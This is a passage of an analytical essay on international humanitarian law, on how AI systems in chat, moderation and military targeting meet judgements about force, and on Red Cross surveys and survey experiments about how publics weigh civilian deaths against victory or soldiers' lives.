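# How populations judge the use of force, and whose norms AI should follow

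## What makes force legitimate, and where does AI have to judge it?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, regardless of who started it. Its core rules forbid attacks aimed at civilians and attacks on military targets that do excessive harm to civilians nearby. Applying these rules takes judgement, and people in different countries judge differently. Soldiers, civilians and distant onlookers now ask AI systems for such judgements, so the companies and armies behind those systems have to decide which answers to build in.

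"Legitimate" has a broader meaning than "lawful". Someone who calls an air strike illegitimate may mean that it broke the laws of war, that the whole war is unjust, or that the strike was wrong whatever the law allows. An AI system asked whether a strike was legitimate has to pick one of these meanings or distinguish between them.

### The war and the way of fighting it

Lawyers separate the question of whether a state may go to war (*jus ad bellum*) from the question of how it must fight (*jus in bello*, another name for IHL). The United Nations Charter of 1945 governs the decision to go to war, and forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. IHL applies once the fighting has begun, and it binds an invader and a country defending itself equally.

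The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation mandated by states to protect and assist people in war, defends this separation on practical and humanitarian grounds. If the rules depended on the justice of the cause, the ICRC (2017) argues, nobody could apply them, because every party would claim to be the victim of aggression. Civilians also need protection whichever side they belong to. *The equal application of the laws of war*, an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues that giving the side with the better cause more rights in combat, as some people favour, is unsound in conception and impossible to put into practice.

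### A command post under an apartment block

In a hypothetical case, an enemy command post occupies the ground floor of an apartment block. The attacker's planners expect an air strike on it to kill ten civilians. A ground raid would probably spare the civilians but lead to the deaths of three attacking soldiers. The enemy shelled a town the day before. A military planner, a resident of the block and a reader abroad each ask an AI whether the strike is legitimate. The case doesn't specify who started the war because that doesn't affect the answer under IHL.

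Distinction is the rule that attacks may aim only at combatants and military objects. Under *Additional Protocol I* (1977), which supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions, a building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A home can meet this test through its use, and one used as a working command post very likely does. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that a house is serving no military purpose and that a person is a civilian. The residents upstairs remain protected even if the building is a military objective, because civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

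So the planner may treat the command post as a target, but the rule of proportionality still applies to the ten people. Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol in effect requires an attacker to estimate the civilian deaths, injuries and damage the attack will probably cause, weigh them against the specific military gain expected from it, and call it off if the harm would be excessive by comparison.

The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a strike that kills people nobody could have known about does not necessarily break the rule, while a reckless strike may break it even if no one dies. The expected gain has to be "concrete and direct", which leaves little room for distant hopes about how the war might go. The article sets no number for "excessive", so it doesn't say how much harm to residents destroying a command post could justify. A post that is directing an assault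 tonight weighs more than one whose staff are packing up to leave. The case doesn't indicate which of these it is, so anyone answering the planner honestly would have to ask.

In *Principles and rules of international humanitarian law* (2020), a paper on explosive weapons in towns, the ICRC argues that the harm side of the comparison must also include indirect effects that attackers can reasonably foresee. If the bomb would cut the water supply to a nearby hospital, the estimate must include the people who would suffer as a result. The ICRC doubts that armed forces take enough account of such effects, and thinks that some attacks would fail the test if they did.

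Precautions are a separate duty, and perhaps a more awkward one in this case. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. Here, a warning would empty the command post along with the flats. They must also cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. According to a report of an ICRC expert meeting, incidental harm to civilians can be lawful only if the attacker has taken all feasible precautions and also expected no excessive harm. So the strike could pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful if the raid was a feasible way to do the same job. The treaty does not spell out whether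 a plan that would lose three soldiers counts as "feasible". The ICRC's view is that the answer must take account of humanitarian considerations as well as military ones.

The ICRC argues in its 2020 paper that the rules already take both military necessity and humanity into account, and that a commander can invoke necessity to depart from a rule only where that rule expressly allows it. On this view, necessity is not a general exception, though people sometimes treat it as one. The Protocol has a few provisions that allow such departures. Article 54, for instance, forbids destroying a population's food and water supplies, but lets a state defending its own territory against invasion do so on land it controls if military necessity is imperative. The article on attacks against civilians has no such exception, and its rules apply "in all circumstances".

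The enemy in the case has behaved badly too. Article 58 requires a defender to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in densely populated areas, and Article 51 forbids using civilians as shields. Breaching either article does not release the attacker from its duties to the residents. The Protocol also bans reprisals against civilians, so under it yesterday's shelling does not release the attacker either, although many people feel it should count for something.

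Several states have never ratified the Protocol, but much of it binds them anyway as customary law, the rules that grow out of the general practice of states when states accept that practice as law. Maritano (2025), in *Twenty years on*, reports that an ICRC study gathered practice from around the world, with in-depth research in nearly fifty countries, and identified 161 customary rules, 135 of which apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, list the proportionality test as one of these rules, in almost the same words as the treaty.

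### Where an AI meets these judgements

The simplest setting is a conversation. The resident and the reader abroad would probably ask an ordinary chatbot their question. If it replies that the answer depends on the military value of the post and whether a raid was feasible, it has applied IHL. If it replies that killing ten civilians is never acceptable, it has applied a stricter standard, and the person asking may not notice that anyone chose a standard.

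Social media moderation is a less obvious case, but the rules that platforms enforce contain judgements about force. Under its *Violence and Incitement* policy, Meta removes threats of deadly violence but generally leaves up statements such as a hope that someone will kill "the terrorists". It also removes posts in which people admit to serious violence, but exempts violence by police, soldiers and state security personnel. The exemption covers a soldier who writes about the raid on the command post, but not a fighter from a non-state militia. Meta says its policies are the same around the world, but it has made exceptions. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it let users in certain countries call for violence against Russia and its military (Barrett, 2022, *Facebook users in Ukraine can now post 'Death to Putin'*). Within days it narrowed the permission to users in Ukraine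 writing about the invasion (Columbia Journalism Review, *War in Ukraine is the latest platform moderation challenge*).

People still write these policies, but AI increasingly applies them. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that language models had already taken over half of the requests that once went to Meta's human reviewers.

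Military planners use AI before anyone decides to attack. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) reports that decision-support systems are "now fully integrated" into current armed conflicts. These systems combine sources such as satellite images, sensor data and phone signals into analyses and recommendations. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* describes how computers in some countries already estimate the civilian deaths an attack would cause, a figure commanders use when they assess proportionality. Language models can also discuss an enemy's intentions and draft courses of action. In the running case, if the system's draft lists three kinds of air strike and no raid, it has in effect settled the question of precautions before the planner has thought about it.

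AI that supports targeting goes a step further by finding and ranking targets. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, a US military platform built by the software company Palantir. According to the Washington think tank CSIS (*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*), a user can pick a target that the software has detected, compare the available aircraft or missiles by criteria such as time, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen. US forces used Maven in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. They struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a White House count cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) says the Pentagon has reportedly even used AI to evaluate whether the targeting is legal, which is almost exactly the running case, where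 the planner's question goes to a machine.

The gain in speed is clear, but it is much less clear whether civilians are any safer. According to the CSIS analysis, Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that its introduction reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths does not prove that AI caused it, since a faster campaign hits more targets with or without errors. It is also hard to establish what caused the worst known mistake of the Iran war, a US missile strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that outdated maps did not show the building as a school, and that the building had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human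 supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was the more likely cause. Either way, the target was not properly verified, which Article 57 requires of the people who plan an attack.

International humanitarian law places its duties on people. The ICRC insists that the humans who use a system must comply with the law, and that the system's output may inform their legal judgement but must not replace it. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, which worsens under stress. A planner who has only a few minutes to review a confident recommendation may accept it with little scrutiny, so the system's norms matter even when a human gives the final approval. Researchers have begun to test these norms. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) has language models act as agents in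 a simulated conflict and measures their targeting of civilian and dual-use objects.

### How norms get into an AI system

Value specification means deciding which norms an AI system will follow and building them into it. This happens in four places, and different people control them.

Language models pick up ways of talking about war from their training data, which includes enormous amounts of web text, books and code, before anyone has written a rule for them. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have, says the company expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because human text played such a large part in its training.

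Developers use written principles to try to shape what a model has learned from its training data. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution in training to generate artificial examples and rank possible responses. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. Such documents may not cover every model a company makes. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, so a reader cannot assume it shows how a military planner's system would answer.

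Usage rules and contracts limit what a buyer may do with the model. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over a demand for "any lawful use". Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues point out in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that this wording leaves open who interprets the law.

Instructions at deployment come last and change most easily. A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually gives it a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's input. An army could use one to tell a planning assistant how to weigh civilian harm. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, these prompts can change rapidly, and several AI companies keep theirs secret. The developer decides which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a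 "chain of command" in which the model should follow the instruction with the higher level of authority. An army's prompt could therefore change a model's answer about the apartment block only as far as the developer's own rules allow.

### Three proposals

Each of the following proposals would tell a developer what to put in at those four points when people disagree about force.

A legal floor is a minimum standard, drawn from international law, that an AI system applies to every user regardless of local opinion. The planner, the resident and the reader abroad would all get the same account of what the law forbids, and none of them could instruct the system to apply a lower standard.

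Localisation lets a system's norms vary with the country, culture or client it serves. The planner would get an answer based on the norms of their own country or army, and the reader abroad might get a different one.

Deference to the affected population means judging a use of force by whether the people it would harm, or the people on whose behalf it is used, would accept it. In the running case, these are the residents of the block and perhaps also the people of the shelled town. The system would answer all three questioners by that standard.

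## What do people in different countries say about harm to civilians?

A developer who wanted an AI system to follow each country's norms, or the norms of the people in danger, would first have to find out what those norms are. A legal floor, or minimum standard, is also easier to defend if people everywhere already accept it. The most widely quoted evidence comes from the Red Cross, which has surveyed the public about the rules of war several times since 1999. In nearly every country, large majorities want fighters to avoid civilians. Fewer people condemn an attack on enemy fighters in a town where many civilians will die, and countries differ greatly on that question.

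### Four rounds of surveys

The first survey marked the fiftieth anniversary of the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC hired the polling firm Greenberg Research, and Red Cross staff and volunteers interviewed 12,860 people in twelve countries that had been through war, including Afghanistan, Bosnia, Somalia and South Africa. Smaller polls covered France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Switzerland. The ICRC published the results in October 1999 as *The People on War Report*. The results call for some caution because people may give a Red Cross volunteer a more humane answer than they would give anyone else.

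In 2009 the polling company Ipsos put similar questions to about 4,000 people in countries affected by armed conflict. The pollsters WIN/Gallup ran the third survey between June and September 2016, reaching 17,762 people in 16 countries. Ten of these countries were affected by conflict, and the other six were Switzerland and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the "P5"): the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and China. The full results are in the ICRC's *People on War* (2016). For the fourth survey, *Millennials on War* (2019), Ipsos questioned 16,288 people aged 20 to 35 in seven countries in conflict and nine at peace, between June and October 2019.

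The 2016 questionnaire began with a question of principle, about whether combatants attacking to weaken the enemy should attack both combatants and civilians, or attack combatants and "avoid civilians as much as possible". A later question was whether "attacking enemy combatants in populated villages or towns" to weaken the enemy, "knowing that many civilians would be killed", was "wrong" or "just part of war". People had the same two options for attacks on hospitals, ambulances and health workers.

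### The answers in 2016

The table gives the 2016 results in per cent. The first three columns of figures show the answers about populated villages and towns. The last two show how many people wanted combatants to avoid civilians, and how many called attacks on hospitals, ambulances and health workers wrong. Countries are listed alphabetically within each group.

| Country | Survey method | "Wrong" | "Part of war" | Don't know or refused | Avoid civilians | Attacking hospitals "wrong" |
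|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Affected by conflict* | | | | | | |
| Afghanistan | Face to face | 81 | 18 | 1 | 99 | 98 |
| Colombia | Face to face | 77 | 22 | 1 | 95 | 87 |
| Iraq | Phone and face to face | 77 | 22 | 1 | 89 | 87 |
| Israel | Phone and online | 23 | 62 | 15 | 88 | 66 |
| Nigeria | Online, six cities and rural areas | 81 | 18 | 1 | 91 | 91 |
| Palestine | Face to face | 56 | 37 | 8 | 73 | 64 |
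| South Sudan | Phone, capital only | 52 | 27 | 22 | 49 | 60 |
| Syria (Syrians in Lebanon) | Face to face | 66 | 22 | 13 | 72 | 84 |
| Ukraine | Phone, urban only | 79 | 16 | 6 | 71 | 90 |
| Yemen | Phone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| *P5 and Switzerland* | | | | | | |
| China | Online, large cities only | 75 | 24 | 1 | 88 | 76 |
| France | Phone | 54 | 43 | 3 | 89 | 91 |
| Russia | Online, urban only | 68 | 27 | 5 | 75 | 76 |
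| Switzerland | Online | 68 | 27 | 5 | 93 | 95 |
| United Kingdom | Online | 46 | 40 | 14 | 87 | 88 |
| United States | Online | 36 | 50 | 14 | 78 | 76 |
| *All 16 countries (published total)* | | 59 | 34 | 7 | 83 | 82 |

There is close to a consensus that combatants should avoid civilians. Overall, 83% held this view, while 8% would let combatants attack civilians too. South Sudan was the only country without a majority for avoiding civilians, and a fifth of the people there gave no answer. A majority in all 16 countries called attacks on hospitals wrong, as did 82% of people overall.

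This agreement is on a fairly weak principle, though. A person can choose "as much as possible" and still accept that many civilians will die. In 1999 people had a third option, to attack only combatants and leave civilians alone, which 64% chose in the war-torn countries and 68% chose in the four P5 countries surveyed that year. WIN/Gallup did not offer this option in 2016, so respondents could not say that civilians should never be attacked.

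People can want combatants to avoid civilians and still accept an attack that will kill many of them. In Israel, 88% wanted combatants to avoid civilians, more than in the United States or Russia, yet only 23% said it was wrong to attack fighters in a populated place knowing that many civilians would die. In the United States, 78% wanted combatants to avoid civilians and 36% said such an attack was wrong. A majority in 13 of the 16 countries called it wrong, and Israel was the only country where a clear majority called it "part of war". A developer who wanted a system to follow national opinion in 2016 would have found Americans split, with half calling such an attack part of war, about a third calling it wrong and the rest undecided.

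The answers also don't measure support for the law. The attack in the question resembles the strike on the command post under the apartment block, whose lawfulness depended on the expected military gain and the available precautions. The question includes only a general wish to weaken the enemy and no information about precautions. People may answer "part of war" because they are picturing a lawful strike, or "wrong" because their standard is stricter than the law's. The ICRC nevertheless cites these answers as an example of "more tolerance for certain violations of IHL" in the P5 countries and Switzerland, a description that fits the question about hospitals much better.

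### The gap between 78% and 50%

In the 2016 survey's most quoted finding, 78% of respondents in countries affected by conflict called attacks in populated places wrong, compared with 50% in the P5 countries and Switzerland. The ICRC described this as a "stark contrast" in a shorter booklet for the public, also called *People on War* (2016). An interviewer put the two figures to the ICRC's director-general, Yves Daccord, on PBS News Hour in December 2016.

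The size of this gap depends heavily on how one combines the countries. If every country counts equally, it shrinks from 28 points to 11. The ten conflict-affected countries then average (81 + 77 + 77 + 23 + 81 + 56 + 52 + 66 + 79 + 100) ÷ 10, or about 69%, and the other six average (75 + 54 + 68 + 68 + 46 + 36) ÷ 6, or about 58%.

| How the countries count | Affected by conflict | P5 and Switzerland | Gap in points |
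|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 78% | 50% | 28 |
| Every respondent equally | 69% | 49% | 20 |
| Every country equally | 69% | 58% | 11 |
| Every country equally, without Yemen | 66% | 58% | 8 |

Counting every respondent equally lowers the P5 figure because WIN/Gallup interviewed 5,000 Americans, more than half of all P5 respondents. The published figures correct for the size of the American sample, but the survey report doesn't give each country's weight.

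Weighting by population would explain the 78%, since Nigeria (81%) has far more people than any other country in its group and Israel (23%) has few. It cannot fully explain the 50%, because China has more people than the other five countries in its group combined, and 75% of Chinese respondents said "wrong". Full population weights would lift that group's average above 55%. The pollsters may have counted only the population of the Chinese cities they covered.

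None of these methods is the correct one, so a reader needs to know whether a headline figure describes the average person, as population weights do, or the average country, as equal weights do. On other questions the choice changes the result altogether. In the published figures, 89% of people in conflict-affected countries and 79% in the rest call attacks on hospitals "wrong". With equal weights the figures are 83% and 84%, so the gap disappears. It also disappears for the principle of avoiding civilians, where the published 87% and 81% become roughly 83% and 85%.

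Answers also vary more within each group of countries than between the two groups. The share of people who called attacks in populated places "wrong" ranges from 23% to 100% in the conflict-affected countries and from 36% to 75% in the others.

### How good are the samples?

*People on War 2016*, the ICRC's web page introducing the results, warns that the survey "was not an academic study" and gives only an indication of what people think. The table of methods supports this.

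In the P5 group, everyone but the French answered online, while in the conflict-affected group only the Nigerians and some of the Israelis did. People may choose the more respectable answer when talking to an interviewer, which could have widened the gap between the groups. This can't explain the whole gap, because 81% of Nigerians said "wrong" even though they answered online.

Several samples left out much of the population. In South Sudan the pollsters reached only people in Juba, the capital, and in China only people in ten large cities. The Russian and Ukrainian samples were urban. The Nigerian sample included rural areas but only people who were online. About half of Nigerians used the internet, according to figures Ipsos gave three years later.

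WIN/Gallup could not work inside Syria, so it interviewed Syrians in Lebanon using snowball sampling, starting with a few contacts and asking each to suggest others. The sample therefore depends on the first contacts' social circles and includes only people who had left Syria.

The oddest results come from Yemen, where 100% of the 802 people interviewed by telephone said it was wrong to attack populated places, hospitals or monuments or to deprive civilians of food, and said the same about the deaths of aid workers. Eight hundred people almost never agree so completely. Something may have gone wrong with the sample, the interviews or the data, or people may have thought that only one answer was safe. The report does not comment on the result. Yemenis may well strongly oppose such attacks, but the 100% figure is not good evidence of how strongly.

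The 2019 survey also had problems. In Syria, Ipsos left out Idlib province because of the fighting and asked the local authorities to approve the questionnaire. In insecure Afghan districts where interviewers could approach men but not women, Ipsos replaced the women in the sample with men.

### What "part of war" means

Someone who calls civilian deaths "part of war" may approve of them, or may have given up expecting anything better. The ICRC's 2016 booklet is inconsistent on this. Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, writes that more people have become "resigned" to civilian deaths, while the key findings on the next pages describe "a higher degree of acceptance".

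Other answers in the 2016 survey suggest that many people who call harm to civilians part of war are resigned to it. When told that aid workers are sometimes injured or killed while delivering aid, 35% of respondents called this part of war, almost the same share as for attacks in populated places (34%). Many of them probably meant that it happens in every war, since it's hard to believe that a third of people approve of killing aid workers.

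Some people who would permit torture don't describe it as "part of war". While 27% called torture part of war, 36% said that a captured enemy combatant could be tortured to obtain important military information.

In 1999 people could also answer "both", a sensible reply for anyone who thinks such attacks are wrong and always happen. The 2016 survey did not offer that option, so people with this view had to pick one side. When the ICRC compared the two years, it left out the people who had answered "both" in 1999.

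The wording matters for value specification because a developer who trained a system on these answers and treated "part of war" as consent would turn a sad observation about war into permission to attack.

### Does living through war make people stricter?

Daccord explained the gap to PBS News Hour by saying that people in safe countries feel the fighting is far away and ask themselves "why bother?" He thought the media and the political climate might have made them more tolerant of civilian casualties. Maurer went further when the 2019 survey results came out. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Millennials see catastrophic war as a real likelihood in their lifetime*, he calls it an obvious fact that "the experience of war makes you hate war", though he was talking about weapons.

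The answers from Afghanistan, Colombia and Iraq fit this idea, but those from Israel and Palestine do not. Both societies have lived with the conflict between them for generations. In 2016 the share who said "wrong" was 23% in Israel and 56% in Palestine, both below the 68% in Switzerland, which has not fought a war for more than a century. In South Sudan, which was in a civil war at the time, it was 52%.

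In 2019 the pattern across countries reversed. Ipsos asked young adults whether combatants should avoid civilian casualties as much as possible, even if this makes their military objectives harder to reach, or do "whatever is necessary" to reach those objectives, however many civilians die. Overall, 78% chose the first option and 15% the second. With every country counted equally, about 73% chose the first option in the countries in conflict, compared with 83% in those at peace. Support for the first option was lowest in Palestine (59%), Israel (61%) and South Africa (63%), and highest in Malaysia (91%), Russia (90%) and Switzerland (90%).

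The 2019 survey differed from the 2016 one in its question, age group and some of its countries, so it doesn't refute the 2016 result. But if living in a country at war reliably made people stricter, the pattern should not reverse so easily.

A country's label as "conflict" or "peacetime" is a poor guide to its people's experience of war. In 2019, only 46% of young adults in the conflict countries had personally experienced war. The share ranged from 31% in Ukraine to 96% in Syria. The ICRC's summary of the survey, *Millennials on War*, notes that some of the "peacetime" countries, which it counts as unaffected, may be parties to wars elsewhere.

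Comparing individuals should be a better test. The results are in line with Maurer's view, but most of the apparent effect of experience comes from where the experienced people live. Within the conflict countries, 66% of people with personal experience of war would let captured enemy combatants contact their relatives, against 52% of people without it. Syrians make up about 30% of the experienced group, and 85% of Syrians favoured contact. Even if experience made no difference within any country, the differences between countries in Ipsos' tables would still produce about ten points of this 14-point gap.

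In the 1999 survey, views also differed by whether people had taken a side. In the war-torn countries, 30% of those who supported a side called attacks in populated places part of war, compared with 19% of those who did not. More than two-thirds of Israelis and Palestinians supported a side, compared with 37% of Afghans and 21% of Cambodians. According to the ICRC's 1999 report, people in long, chaotic wars, as in Colombia and Cambodia, were less likely to approve of actions that could harm civilians than people in highly partisan wars that involved whole societies, as in Bosnia and Lebanon. The report adds that suffering can also harden people, because an injury or the loss of a home may increase their hatred of the enemy.

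This explanation accounts for Israel and Palestine better than exposure to war does, but it is still only a correlation. It also doesn't explain why Americans and Chinese, neither of whom had a war at home, differed by 39 points in 2016. The question never identified the attacker, so some people may have imagined their own air force carrying out the attack while others imagined an attack on their own street. The surveys can't be used to separate these two groups.

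### Changes since 1999

The ICRC reported in 2016 that 59% of respondents called attacks in populated places wrong, down from 68% in 1999. Much of that fall probably reflects a change in who answered. People in war-affected countries gave about four-fifths of the answers behind the 1999 figure. In 2016 they were less than half of the sample, and the published percentages imply that weighting reduced their share to about a third. Among people in these countries, the share who called such attacks wrong rose from 71% to 78%.

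Any real decline must therefore have happened in the P5 countries and Switzerland. If every respondent counted equally in 1999, the published figures imply that group was between 50% and 60% that year. It was at 50% in 2016, so it may have dropped by as much as ten points or not at all. The set of countries also changed, as China joined the survey only in 2016 and just five of the conflict-affected places (Afghanistan, Colombia, Israel, Nigeria and Palestine) were in both rounds.

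The 2009 figure is also hard to compare. That year, 88% of people in conflict-affected countries rejected such attacks, ten points more than in 2016, but the question was different. In 2009, interviewers asked whether there was anything combatants should not be allowed to do, and then offered "OK" and "not OK" as answers.

All of these figures are old. The 2016 survey predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the war in Gaza that began in 2023, so its results for Ukraine, Russia, Israel and Palestine describe opinion before these events. An AI system that followed those results today would be following views people held ten years ago.

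The Swedish Red Cross' *Record Year of Violence Against Civilians and Aid Workers* includes a more recent survey of 1,032 people in Sweden, which the polling company Indikator conducted online between 10 and 25 April 2025. Of the respondents, 87% agreed completely or partly that civilians should be protected in war even if this complicates military operations, and 84% believed that attacking civilians is forbidden. But 38% of the men said it is always acceptable to attack a military target to gain an advantage, whatever the consequences for civilians.

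## Will people trade civilian lives for victory or for their own soldiers?

The Red Cross surveys mostly asked about harm to civilians without saying what would be lost by avoiding it. Political scientists ask people to weigh that harm against something else, usually the deaths of soldiers from their own country. They use survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different versions of a scenario, so that researchers can trace differences in the groups' answers to differences in the scenario. In these experiments, many people accept attacks on civilians that large majorities reject in principle. How many accept them depends heavily on how the researchers set up the choice.

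*Israel and the Nuclear Norm*, by Horschig, reports that 85% of Central and Eastern Europeans said in March 2022 that no situation could morally justify using a nuclear weapon, and that Chinese citizens strongly oppose using one under any circumstances. But the political scientist Joshua Schwartz, interviewed by Hazelton in *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, says that a majority or near-majority in the United States, China and other major powers supports a nuclear strike when told it would bring a military gain or save their own country's soldiers.

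These answers don't have to contradict each other, because a question of principle is about one value, while a trade-off question measures which of two values a person puts first. Someone who chooses the strike may still think it is terrible. The trade-off question also names an enemy and usually states that the attack will achieve something, which nobody can be sure of in a real war.

### Hiroshima, moved to Iran

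In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By 2015, only 46% thought it was right, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) doubted that Americans had changed so much. None of the polls had made people choose between the bomb and an invasion, so Sagan and Valentino created a modern version of that choice.

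In a July 2015 survey experiment, a representative sample of Americans read a news story in which Iran responds to US sanctions by attacking an American warship, and Congress declares war. After more than 10,000 American service members have died, the president must choose between sending troops to march on Tehran, which is expected to kill 20,000 more Americans, and bombing an Iranian city to try to end the war. Some people read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, others about one that would kill two million, and others about a conventional strike that would kill 100,000.

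Preble (2017) reports in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* that 56% of respondents preferred the smaller nuclear strike to the ground war, and 67% preferred the conventional strike. Only the strike that would kill two million people was less popular than the ground war.

The study's most striking figure, that 60% of Americans would approve of killing two million Iranian civilians, comes from a different question, which asked whether people would support the president's decision to strike even if they would have chosen otherwise. Some of that 60% must have preferred the ground war. Still, approval barely fell when the death toll rose twentyfold. Sagan told a Harvard audience that the difference was statistically insignificant, but that the lack of a drop in support was politically "very significant", according to The Harvard Crimson (2017).

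Legally, this strike is a much easier case than the one on the command post under the apartment block. Its purpose is to kill civilians, so it breaks the rule of distinction and nobody needs to weigh proportionality. The experiment tests support for noncombatant immunity, the moral principle that forbids deliberately killing civilians. A developer can't use it to estimate how many accidental deaths Americans would accept in a strike on a command post.

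Sagan and Valentino also tested a version in which a deal could end the war. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, would give up political power but stay on as a spiritual leader, with immunity from prosecution for war crimes. Support for the nuclear strike dropped to 40.3%, and 41.1% chose the deal. They were struck that so many people still chose the bomb, but adding the deal also removed the majority for the strike.

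### Did the scenario lead people to approve?

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery based their objection on this kind of sensitivity. In OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*, they argue that the original study offered people a narrow set of attacks and didn't mention law or ethics. In a real war, generals, journalists and human rights groups would bring up both.

In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated the Iran experiment with changes, including letting people answer in their own words. Given that option, most rejected both the strike and the ground war and proposed negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets, according to a summary by UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university. Over 80% agreed strongly or somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack. People who held this view were less likely to approve of the strike, which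 suggests that the principle has some influence even when people face the trade-off.

Another change, raising law and ethics before asking about the strike, made people much less likely to approve of it, whatever they knew about the law. In *Americans Oppose Killing Civilians. Reports Saying Otherwise Are Wrong* (2019), on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter writes that cues about the Geneva Conventions reversed the original result for conventional bombing.

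The order of the questions also affects what people believe is legal. Those who had just considered the Iran scenario were much more likely to say that bombing civilians is legal than those who answered the legal question first. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020) conclude in *Breaking Bad?* that asking people their preferences about war crimes worsens their understanding of the rules, and that telling them about earlier results can inflate support.

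Sagan and Valentino replied in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* (2020), a published exchange between the two pairs. They restated their original conclusion that Americans' commitment to noncombatant immunity is shallow "when provoked, and in conditions where saving U.S. soldiers is at stake". They wrote that they found the support for the strike deeply troubling and had themselves proposed research into what might reduce it.

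The replication fits that conclusion better than the tone of the dispute suggests. If a short reminder about the law can reverse a majority, public opinion is not very firm with or without the reminder. Sagan and Valentino have shown that many Americans will endorse a massacre when someone in authority offers it as one of two options and nobody mentions the law. Carpenter and Montgomery have shown that most Americans don't arrive at that option by themselves. Which result predicts behaviour in a real war depends on who describes the choice to the public, and no survey can determine that in advance.

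Provocation seems to matter too. In a later study by Sagan's team, 77% of Americans opposed a hypothetical preventive strike on North Korea, according to Carpenter. When Carpenter's research group asked again in July 2024 about a nuclear strike on an Iranian city, a majority opposed it. Carpenter (2025), in *US public opinion could tie Trump's hands in war with Iran*, adds that only about half of the Americans with military training said they would obey an order to launch it, while over a third said they would refuse.

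Americans have since had a real war with Iran to judge. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran* cites a *Washington Post* survey of 1 March 2026 in which 52% opposed air strikes on Iran and 39% supported them. But that question was about whether to attack at all, so it doesn't show how respondents would weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives.

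### Changing the numbers and the options

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a newer experiment, measures how much the set-up of the scenario can change people's answers. In autumn 2024, 2,957 Americans read versions of the Iran story. They were paid volunteers from an online panel, well educated on average and split almost equally between Democrats and Republicans, so their levels of support may not match the whole country's. The differences between versions are more reliable because the versions were assigned at random.

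When the story gave no figure for American deaths in the ground war, 13.8% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When 40,000 soldiers were at risk, 50% preferred the strike. The same change raised support for a strike that would kill two million from 14.8% to 35.9%. When 1,000 or fewer soldiers were at risk, support was about the same whether the bomb would kill 100,000 people or two million.

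Above that, many people seem to have compared the two death tolls as a ratio. One person who rejected the larger strike wrote, "I think that 100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok." This reasoning roughly resembles proportionality, but with soldiers saved in place of military advantage.

Later in the survey, everyone saw the ground war and both nuclear strikes side by side. Among people who had first seen only the strike that would kill two million, support for using some nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40%, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. One of them called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". Among people who had first seen only the smaller strike, support barely changed, going from 31.6% to 32.2%.

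Military planners also choose from lists of options, which software increasingly helps to write. The experiment tested members of the public, so it doesn't show that planners would react the same way, but it does give a reason to care which options a decision-support system lists alongside the strike on the apartment block. If the system lists three kinds of air strike and one is very destructive, the other two could look restrained.

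### Which considerations count

It is hard to tell from the Iran experiments why people choose as they do, because a single choice mixes several considerations. In August 2017, Dill and Schubiger ran a conjoint experiment to separate these considerations (*Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, 2021). In this kind of experiment, people compare pairs of options whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate the effect of each feature.

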